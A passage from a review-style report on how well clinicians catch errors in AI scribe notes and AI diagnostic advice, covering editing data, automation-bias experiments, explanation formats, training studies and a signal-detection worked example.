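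Both studies also leave out many drafts that clinicians may have rejected completely. Zhou and colleagues started the second study with 98,331 pairs and excluded 32,034 because the final section was empty. Some clinicians may have preferred to write that section elsewhere, but others may have judged the draft too poor to use, in which case a study of edits would miss some of the strongest corrections.

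### What an unedited note can mean

When a draft goes unedited, the clinician may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or signed it without reading it. At Davis, physicians reported no problem in 68% of the drafts they rated, compared with the 14.9% that went unedited. All the unedited notes could therefore have been sound, but some may have contained errors that a quick look would have revealed. Taylor and colleagues do not report error ratings for the unedited notes, so their data don't show which is true.

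Editing a note does not prove that the physician read it carefully, either. About 85% of the Davis notes had some edits, but physicians found one of the four kinds of problem in only 32% of the drafts they rated. If both samples were typical, at least half of all drafts were edited even though physicians had found no such problem in them. The physicians may have added examination findings that they had not said aloud, or adjusted the style.

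The amount of editing is also a poor measure of its importance. If a doctor has stopped a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, but the draft reads "continue metformin", changing one word corrects a potentially harmful error. Another doctor might rewrite half the history for style and miss the same mistake.

Measuring reading time could help identify unread notes, but few studies do so. O'Kane and colleagues say that measures of the editing burden are uncommon, and report an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. Clinicians in a simulation know their editing is being studied, and they may take less time in a busy clinic. A note may also stay open for five minutes only because the doctor is talking to a nurse.

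Hospitals can still learn from editing data if they follow it over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that clinicians leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign that they have become less vigilant. A rise in unedited notes could also mean that the scribe has improved, so the hospital would need to check a sample against recordings. Medical Economics (2026) describes a review that mentions clinicians who do not recognise their own notes, which is an anecdotal sign that some are already inattentive.

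### What clinicians notice without help

In a preprint posted in August 2026 and summarised by Fox and colleagues, a scribe vendor's researchers compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

The two figures would show that clinicians notice about a quarter of faulty notes only if every note the software flagged was faulty, the software missed none, and the clinicians flagged no sound notes. The summary does not establish any of this. The software may have flagged wording that most doctors would accept, and both the clinicians and the software may have missed the same omissions. The vendor also has an interest in the lower figure, although it published both.

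Asking more clinicians would not necessarily settle what counts as an error. In a related preprint, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Planting errors in the notes avoids much of this disagreement.

The number of complaints about a scribe is an even poorer guide to how often its notes are wrong. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent from within the scribe's app. Over 16 months, they commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians sent any comments, and one of them sent 151.

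Most of the comments were about possible safety problems, most often wrong medicines, doses or instructions. Dai and colleagues warn that drafts without comments may still have had problems, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians may also have missed errors. A hospital that relied on these comments would know almost nothing about the drafts of the other 415 physicians.

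### What signing added to dictated notes

Older research on dictation gives a clearer picture of correction because researchers could compare every version of a note with the recording. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result.

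The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and counted the differences at every stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through problems such as incorrect billing. The sample included 75 discharge summaries:

| Version of the discharge summaries | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
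|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 3,892 | 248 |
| After the transcriptionist | 195 | 13 |
| After the physician signed | 163 | 6 |

The number of errors fell by 95% after the transcriptionists' work and by a further 16%, from 195 to 163, after the physicians' review. The number of serious errors fell from 13 to six after the physicians' review. Those last numbers are small, but they suggest that physicians were more likely to correct serious errors than minor ones.

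O'Kane and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, because the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% (138 notes) to 7.8% (17 notes). But only 32 notes still had such an error when the signing physicians received them, so most of the improvement was not due to their review.

Some physicians evidently did not read their notes with care. When transcriptionists could not understand a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. These marks are much easier to notice than a fluent sentence about an examination that never happened.

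Other physicians read the text closely enough to add information to 59 notes and delete some from 37. Notes waited a median of more than 23 hours for a signature, but the study did not record how long physicians spent reading them.

Dictation is an imperfect comparison for AI scribes because physicians who dictate choose the content themselves. They also received text that a transcriptionist had already corrected, so they had fewer and probably harder errors to find. Clinicians who use an AI scribe usually receive a draft that no transcriptionist has corrected.

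The transcriptionists' success is evidence for two of the four views, because they were trained to correct text and also had the recording and time set aside for the job. The study cannot show how much each of these contributed. Its error counts are also imperfect. In a subset of 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors missed about 22% of those the other found, even though they had an accurate transcript to compare with.

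### A day with twenty drafts

If a GP has 20 drafts to sign in one day, about six would contain an error that survived the strict review, at the rate Fox and colleagues found. How many are still wrong after signing depends on the share of errors the GP catches, which nobody has measured reliably for scribe drafts in ordinary practice.

Two assumed rates give an idea of the range. At 50%, the GP would do about as well as the physicians did with clinically significant errors in dictated discharge summaries. At 80%, the GP would do about as well as the researchers who compared dictated notes with an accurate transcript. The table applies both rates to several estimates of how often drafts are faulty, and assumes that the GP corrects every fault he or she notices:

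| Share of drafts with an error | Faulty drafts out of 20 | Still faulty at a 50% hit rate | Still faulty at an 80% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.3%: confirmed by the strict review | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 24.8%: the same, without invented identities and dates | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 96.5%: anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 19.3 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| 5.3%: rated as a serious risk by physicians at Davis | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

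On the first row's figures, the GP would leave about 16 faulty notes in patients' records over a week of five such days at the lower hit rate, and six at the higher one. On the last row's figures, the GP would sign between one and three notes a week with an error that could seriously harm someone.

The table is based on one error per faulty draft. The faulty notes that Fox and colleagues found had at least 1.5 distinct errors on average, and a GP who corrects one may miss another. If three of the six faulty drafts had one error and the other three had two, nearly four would still be faulty after the GP's check at a 50% hit rate, and nearly two at 80%.

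Clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes per draft. At that rate, the GP would need an hour and a half to check all 20. Correcting only the six faulty drafts would take less than half an hour, but the GP cannot tell which six are faulty without checking all 20.

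## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice from decision support

A GP who doubts a dose in an AI scribe's draft can look for it in the transcript, if the clinic keeps one, but a radiologist who doubts an AI tool's rating of a mammogram has no similar record to consult. A biopsy may show weeks later whether the rating was right, but the radiologist has to decide today. They have to form their own view of the case, compare it with the tool's advice and, where the two differ, choose which to trust.

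Whether to follow a tool's advice depends on how often the tool is right about similar patients, and clinicians often don't know that. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the model performed overall.

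### When the advice comes first

If clinicians see the advice before forming their own view, that view may not be independent, because the advice can influence which evidence they gather. For example, if a tool suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient, the doctor might ask about cough and fever, hear that the patient has both, and feel reassured without asking about the patient's swollen calf, which would have pointed to a blood clot in the lung.

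An eye-tracking study reviewed by Sánchez suggests that missing advice can have the same effect. Ten people who read breast scans for the NHS assessed the same 60 examinations twice, once with prompts from an AI tool and once unaided. Of the cancers the tool had overlooked, they detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. The readers may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find, although the study was small and its test set included many AI errors by design.

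In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Sánchez proposes that the risk also depends on how much work it takes to check the advice. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, although Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) also report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

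### The 2023 mammography experiment

Sánchez considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

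When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Moderately experienced readers did little better, dropping from 81.3% to 24.8%. The most experienced group started at 82.3% and still got 45.5% right when the suggestion was wrong.

The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers simulated the AI, no patient depended on the ratings, and 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use. It is unclear whether these conditions made the radiologists more or less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The frequent errors gave them more chances to become suspicious, but the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged them to trust the AI.

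### How far experience protects

Two newer studies found that experience gave clinicians more protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

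In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a placement in breast imaging. The residents read 15 invented cases as text, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and others saw one that was deliberately wrong.

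The early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% with sound estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

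No resident worked without AI, so the early-stage group's 32-point fall includes the loss of help from sound estimates as well as any harm from being misled by wrong ones. The errors were also large, at 33 to 80 percentage points from the sound estimates. A fifth-year resident who easily dismisses a 5% risk for an obviously suspicious lump might still accept an estimate with a smaller error.

These findings give some support to those who want trainees to build clinical knowledge before they rely on AI. They don't show that writing notes is the way to build it, and the mammography experiment suggests that even long experience may not be enough for clinicians to reject wrong advice.

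### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without having followed it, simply because the case is hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by running their diagnostic assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some.

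Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, the doctor could see a decision-support assistant. The assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

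Overall, doctors' lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they could not. Much of what looked like deference was therefore a mistake that doctors also made without seeing the suggestion. The remaining difference was about 17 percentage points after adjustment, but it could be due to chance (P = .09).

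Subtracting the published counts suggests that doctors' first diagnosis was correct in about six of the 51 consultations where they could see the wrong suggestion, and in about 14 of the 47 where they could not. The researchers did not test this difference, but it is consistent with the findings above.

The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, partly because they used the results without AI to decide which cases were hard. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The study design also favoured the assistant, because the doctors working without it had no reference materials. If the pattern holds, doctors should be most careful with advice about cases they would normally find easy.

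### AI-trained physicians and planted errors

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial to measure automation bias by planting errors in a language model's advice. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering how to write prompts and evaluate output critically.

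Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the original recommendations, and the rest were offered versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss in them was about 28 points.

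Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still lost 14 points when given wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have lost more without the course.

In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning shown with the advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

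The trial tested these signals together, so it cannot show which helped. The traffic light could also falsely reassure physicians if all three models made the same mistake. Still, the result supports the view that software can help people check advice even when there is no source text to compare it with.

### Whether explanations help

In a study of 223 healthcare professionals described by Liu and colleagues, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. An explanation might help a clinician find the faulty step in the AI's reasoning, or it might only make a wrong answer more persuasive. Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently prevent this loss of accuracy and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

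Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats for GPT-4's output with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI, and the others each saw one of the formats below. The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

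| What GPT-4 provided | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over control | Wrong diagnosis matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

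Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may also have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. It was no longer significant when they included only cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in all of them, though this also removed the cases where the formats differed most. The step-by-step version was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so a few unusual cases could have affected the result.

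There is better evidence that the list is dangerous. Doctors commonly list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but here the list seems to have had the opposite effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, which makes a reader less likely to think of a sixth.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is for clinicians to make their own judgement before they see the advice. The supervisor's questions in DEFT-AI work this way, and people in the research mentioned earlier relied less on AI when they had to decide first. A radiologist could record a rating, then reveal the AI's rating and explain any change. Written first opinions also let the hospital see how often clinicians and the tool disagree. Sánchez proposes this disagreement rate as a possible safety measure, but nobody has yet validated it.

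However, relying less on AI is an improvement only if most of the advice clinicians reject is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Doctors who have already formed a hypothesis may be more likely to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

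The better order therefore probably depends on who is using the tool and for what. Committing first makes sense for an experienced radiologist whose tool often raises false alarms. It could do patients more harm when a GP faces a rare disease that the tool would flag but the GP would not have considered. None of the experiments described above compared the two orders directly.

### Reviewing a patient the doctor never met

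In these experiments, clinicians examined the case themselves. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews the patient by text, with a doctor reviewing the case later. The system is designed to gather the history without giving the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then drafts a SOAP note and a message to the patient, both with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The doctor can read the transcript and edit everything, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

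The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors interviewed patients with the same conditions under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced primary care doctors reviewed the results without knowing who or what had done each interview. Other doctors, who knew the correct diagnoses, then rated the notes before and after editing.

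The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. The reviewers could evidently improve a weak draft, but g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less to correct.

The reviewers were better at correcting factual errors. g-AMIE sometimes got the conversation wrong. In one case it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected errors of this kind. Reviewers can check what a patient said against the transcript, but they can't use it to determine which diagnosis is best.

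It also contains only the answers to questions that somebody asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group (40.0% and 51.7%). Even a good clinician would not ask about all of them. But if a missing answer mattered, the reviewer could not simply ask the patient, and in interviews some reviewers wanted more flexible ways to contact patients.

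Reviewing was also hard work, taking about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes. The raters thought the reviewer's final decision was appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In the other half, their most common objection was to how the reviewer had edited the note.

The study probably underestimates what reviewers can contribute. The reviewers had no training in this unusual way of working, and some edited with billing or later care in mind, which the raters may not have valued. The researchers, most of them at Google, also warn that standard ways of rating notes may not work well for AI text. The results still suggest that a doctor's approval does not by itself improve a good AI diagnosis.

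### What it costs to override good advice

Experiments with planted errors measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Clinicians can also reject right advice, and this matters more as the tools improve. Suppose an AI tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a clinician working alone is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be right in 72 cases and both wrong in two. In the other 26, only one would be right, the AI in 18 and the clinician in eight. The result depends on how the clinician settles those 26 disagreements:

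| Clinician's approach | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own view | 18 | 0 | 80 |
| Usually keeps own view | 14 | 1 | 83 |
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 8 | 90 |
| Judges most disagreements correctly | 4 | 2 | 92 |

The clinician in the second row rejects seven of the eight wrong suggestions and would score very well on a test that planted an error in every case, but makes seven more mistakes per 100 cases than one who always follows the AI. Clinicians need good judgement about when to disagree to do better than the AI, and even then they make only two fewer mistakes. If the AI were right in only 70 cases, always following it would be worse than ignoring it.

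In practice, clinicians and software often err on the same cases, because a difficult case can mislead both. In the Madrid simulation, doctors who could not see the assistant's advice made the same mistake in 40% of the consultations where the assistant was wrong. This overlap leaves clinicians fewer chances to correct the software's errors.

The same simulation gives a rough count of how often doctors accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. With the assistant visible, doctors put a wrong suggestion first in 29 of the 140 consultations. In 16 others, the assistant's main suggestion was right but the doctors' first diagnosis was something else. Overall, the main suggestion was right in 89 consultations and the doctors' first diagnosis in 79. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the assistant alone and doctors who used it, so this gap is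 not firm evidence that the assistant was better.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation.

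*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay described by Medical Economics, proposes that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor's review could make care worse.

Mammography screening shows that human involvement does not always cancel the benefit of AI. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also reviewed by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), and the reading workload fell by 44%. Radiologists can therefore benefit from a tool that is usually right, even if its wrong suggestions sometimes mislead them.

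Counting correct decisions also ignores that some mistakes do more harm than others. With the thyroid lump described earlier, wrongly rejecting the AI's warning could delay cancer treatment, while wrongly accepting it could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. A hospital deciding how readily its doctors should override a tool would need to know how accurate the tool is on local patients, how accurate the doctors are on their own with the same cases, and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

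## Whether practice improves error detection

No published trial has tested whether practice makes clinicians better at finding errors in an AI scribe's notes. The Yale trial gave students real scribe notes, but nobody taught them to check the notes or planted errors for them to find. Raka and colleagues call for such trials but do not design one.

Teachers have evaluated short courses on AI advice, and researchers in other fields have studied how people learn to catch rare faults. People can clearly learn to find familiar kinds of errors, but it is much less clear whether practice helps them with unfamiliar errors, or in jobs where nobody tells them what they missed.

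### What short courses have measured

*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic. Each resident asked a language model about an invented patient, then compared the answer with the ones one or two colleagues had received. The answers often differed. The teacher then introduced three checks: rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changes, looking up the claims in a trusted source, and considering whether the advice suits the particular patient.

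Before the workshop, 60.4% of 53 residents said they were confident that they could critically appraise AI output, compared with 79.5% of 44 afterwards. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each resident's answers from before and after, and some of the difference may come from who replied. More importantly, the researchers did not measure whether residents could find errors, so the survey shows only that a larger share felt able to judge AI output.

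Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then measured their accuracy on a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

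All the students attended the lecture on AI's limits, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Some students were still misled minutes or days later, as were some physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial after the 20-hour course.

### Two student studies that seem to disagree

In June 2026, an editorial in *npj Digital Medicine* compared two studies of how AI affects students' reasoning. The first, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), followed 372 medical students in China through 12 months of hospital rotations. The students used AI diagnostic tools under the supervision of senior doctors. They completed questionnaires at the start, after six months and at the end on how much they used the tools, how well they understood AI and how critically they thought.

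Students who used the tools more at the start tended to report better critical thinking a year later, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. The association was modest (0.237 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use). Yang and colleagues estimate that 38% of it was explained by better understanding of AI, but the effects they report (0.142 out of 0.237) imply 60%. The association may also have arisen because keen or able students used the tools more and would have improved anyway. The study measured students' opinions of their own thinking and did not test whether they could find errors in AI answers.

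The second study was a randomised trial with 111 students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations harmed the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results for 25 exam-style questions:

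| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 3) | Wrong answers that matched the misleading option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. This is a good reason not to treat the higher confidence after the Mayo workshop as evidence of better checking.

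The students probably did not know enough to judge the explanations. Those without an explanation answered 21% of questions correctly, close to the 20% expected from guessing if each question had five options, as is common in such exams. The researchers also made every explanation either wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas real AI advice often mixes the two.

Some of the misleading explanations misled far more students than others. Of the students who saw the most persuasive one, 82% chose the wrong answer it supported, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. For less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. If a course planted only unconvincing errors, students could therefore score well without being prepared for the errors that mislead people most.

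In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that the two studies may not conflict, because students in the first worked through real cases with a senior doctor, while those in the second answered test questions alone. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in the students' seniority, the tools and the outcomes. All the students in the first study were supervised, so it cannot show how much supervision contributed. Neither study compared students who were taught to check AI output with students who were not, so neither shows whether practice improves error detection.

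### Why the hit rate alone misleads

Suppose a learner checks 20 faulty notes and 20 sound ones before a course. She flags eight of the faulty notes and two of the sound ones. After the course, she checks 20 new notes of each kind and flags 14 faulty notes and six sound ones. Her hit rate has risen from 40% to 70%, but her false-alarm rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%.

Signal detection theory can separate better judgement from greater suspicion. It assumes that every note arouses some suspicion in the reader, and that the amounts form one bell-shaped curve for faulty notes and another for sound ones. Faulty notes arouse more suspicion on average, but the curves overlap. The reader flags any note that arouses suspicion above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who cannot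 tell faulty notes from sound ones. A reader who lowers the threshold flags more faulty notes (hits) and more sound ones (false alarms), but d-prime stays the same.

To calculate d-prime, one converts each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% has a z-score of zero, lower rates have negative scores and higher rates have positive ones. Subtracting the z-score of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate gives d-prime:

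| Result | Hits | False alarms | Calculation | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | −0.25 − (−1.28) | 1.0 |
| After, more suspicious | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.52 − (−0.52) | 1.0 |
| After, better at telling notes apart | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.52 − (−1.28) | 1.8 |

In the second row, the learner has only become more suspicious. In the third row, her hits rise to 14 while her false alarms stay at two, which means she has become better at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

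Greater suspicion may still be useful if a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm takes one minute to check. But a hospital might achieve that with a warning on the screen instead of a course. If 20 of a clinic's 100 drafts were faulty, the suspicious reader would find 14 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other drafts, while the more accurate reader would also find 14 but wrongly flag only eight.

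The standard error of the change in one learner's d-prime is about 0.7 with only 40 notes before practice and 40 after, so even a rise from 1.0 to 1.8 could easily be luck. D-prime also doesn't measure whether the learner flagged a note for the right reason or corrected it properly, so teachers need to record those separately.

Published results seldom include both rates, but *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough calculation of d-prime. The researchers asked 148 final-year students at Imperial College London whether GPT-3.5, an early language model, had answered each of ten exam questions correctly. Five of the answers were wrong. On average, 71% of the students who responded recognised a wrong answer as wrong, and 43% called a correct answer wrong. These rates give a d-prime of about 0.7, which is lower than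 the invented learner's before her course.

The students said that pathology teaching and interactive cases had helped them most, and Waldock and colleagues conclude that people need adequate knowledge of a subject before they can judge AI answers about it. The study did not compare students with and without that teaching. Participation fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another, and the students who stopped responding may have been less certain than the rest.

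### Warning people and letting them see failures

A warning is a simpler alternative to practice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first with suggestions from a biased AI and later alone. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their tendency to follow its mistakes more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. The error warning also made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they worked alone.

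A general warning helped too, but in the third experiment people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The task was easy, and anyone could see the errors by looking at the sample. Clinicians, by contrast, often have to go back to the consultation to see an error in a note.

Medical students may also respond differently. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the warning did not meaningfully change students' diagnostic behaviour. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, the students already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, so a warning may have had little room to reduce their reliance on it.

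*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that software can fail with letting them experience its failures. Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process-control system with the help of software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some received wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the software could make mistakes. The researchers then recorded how much of the available information each person looked up before accepting a recommendation.

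In an experiment with 24 participants, those who had experienced failures during training checked more, though still not everything they should have. This is the best experimental support for letting trainees see a scribe fail before they rely on it. However, the experiment was too small to show much about whether the training stopped people from following wrong advice.

The experiment's participants could always look up the readings they needed. A clinician with access to a transcript is in a similar position and might respond to the training by searching the transcript more often, but one whose clinic has deleted the recording has much less to look up. The failures in the experiment were also wrong diagnoses, not omissions. So a trainee who had seen an AI scribe invent an examination might search for other inventions and still not think to look for a missing symptom.

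Vicente and Matute cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less, but warn that this can turn into excessive reluctance to use it. A training programme that showed only failures would therefore have trouble teaching clinicians how much to trust an AI.

Learners probably need feedback on how they did to get better at detecting errors. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a quasi-experimental study, physicians who had to judge whether they could trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses diagnosed no more accurately than physicians who skipped this step. The first group overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the exercise included no warning that they were trusting it too much.

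### False weapons in airport luggage

Airports have built practice into security screeners' work. Their X-ray machines can insert an artificial image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine then shows whether it had inserted one. It also shows them any inserted image they missed. This gives screeners feedback that they might otherwise almost never get, because real weapons are so rare.

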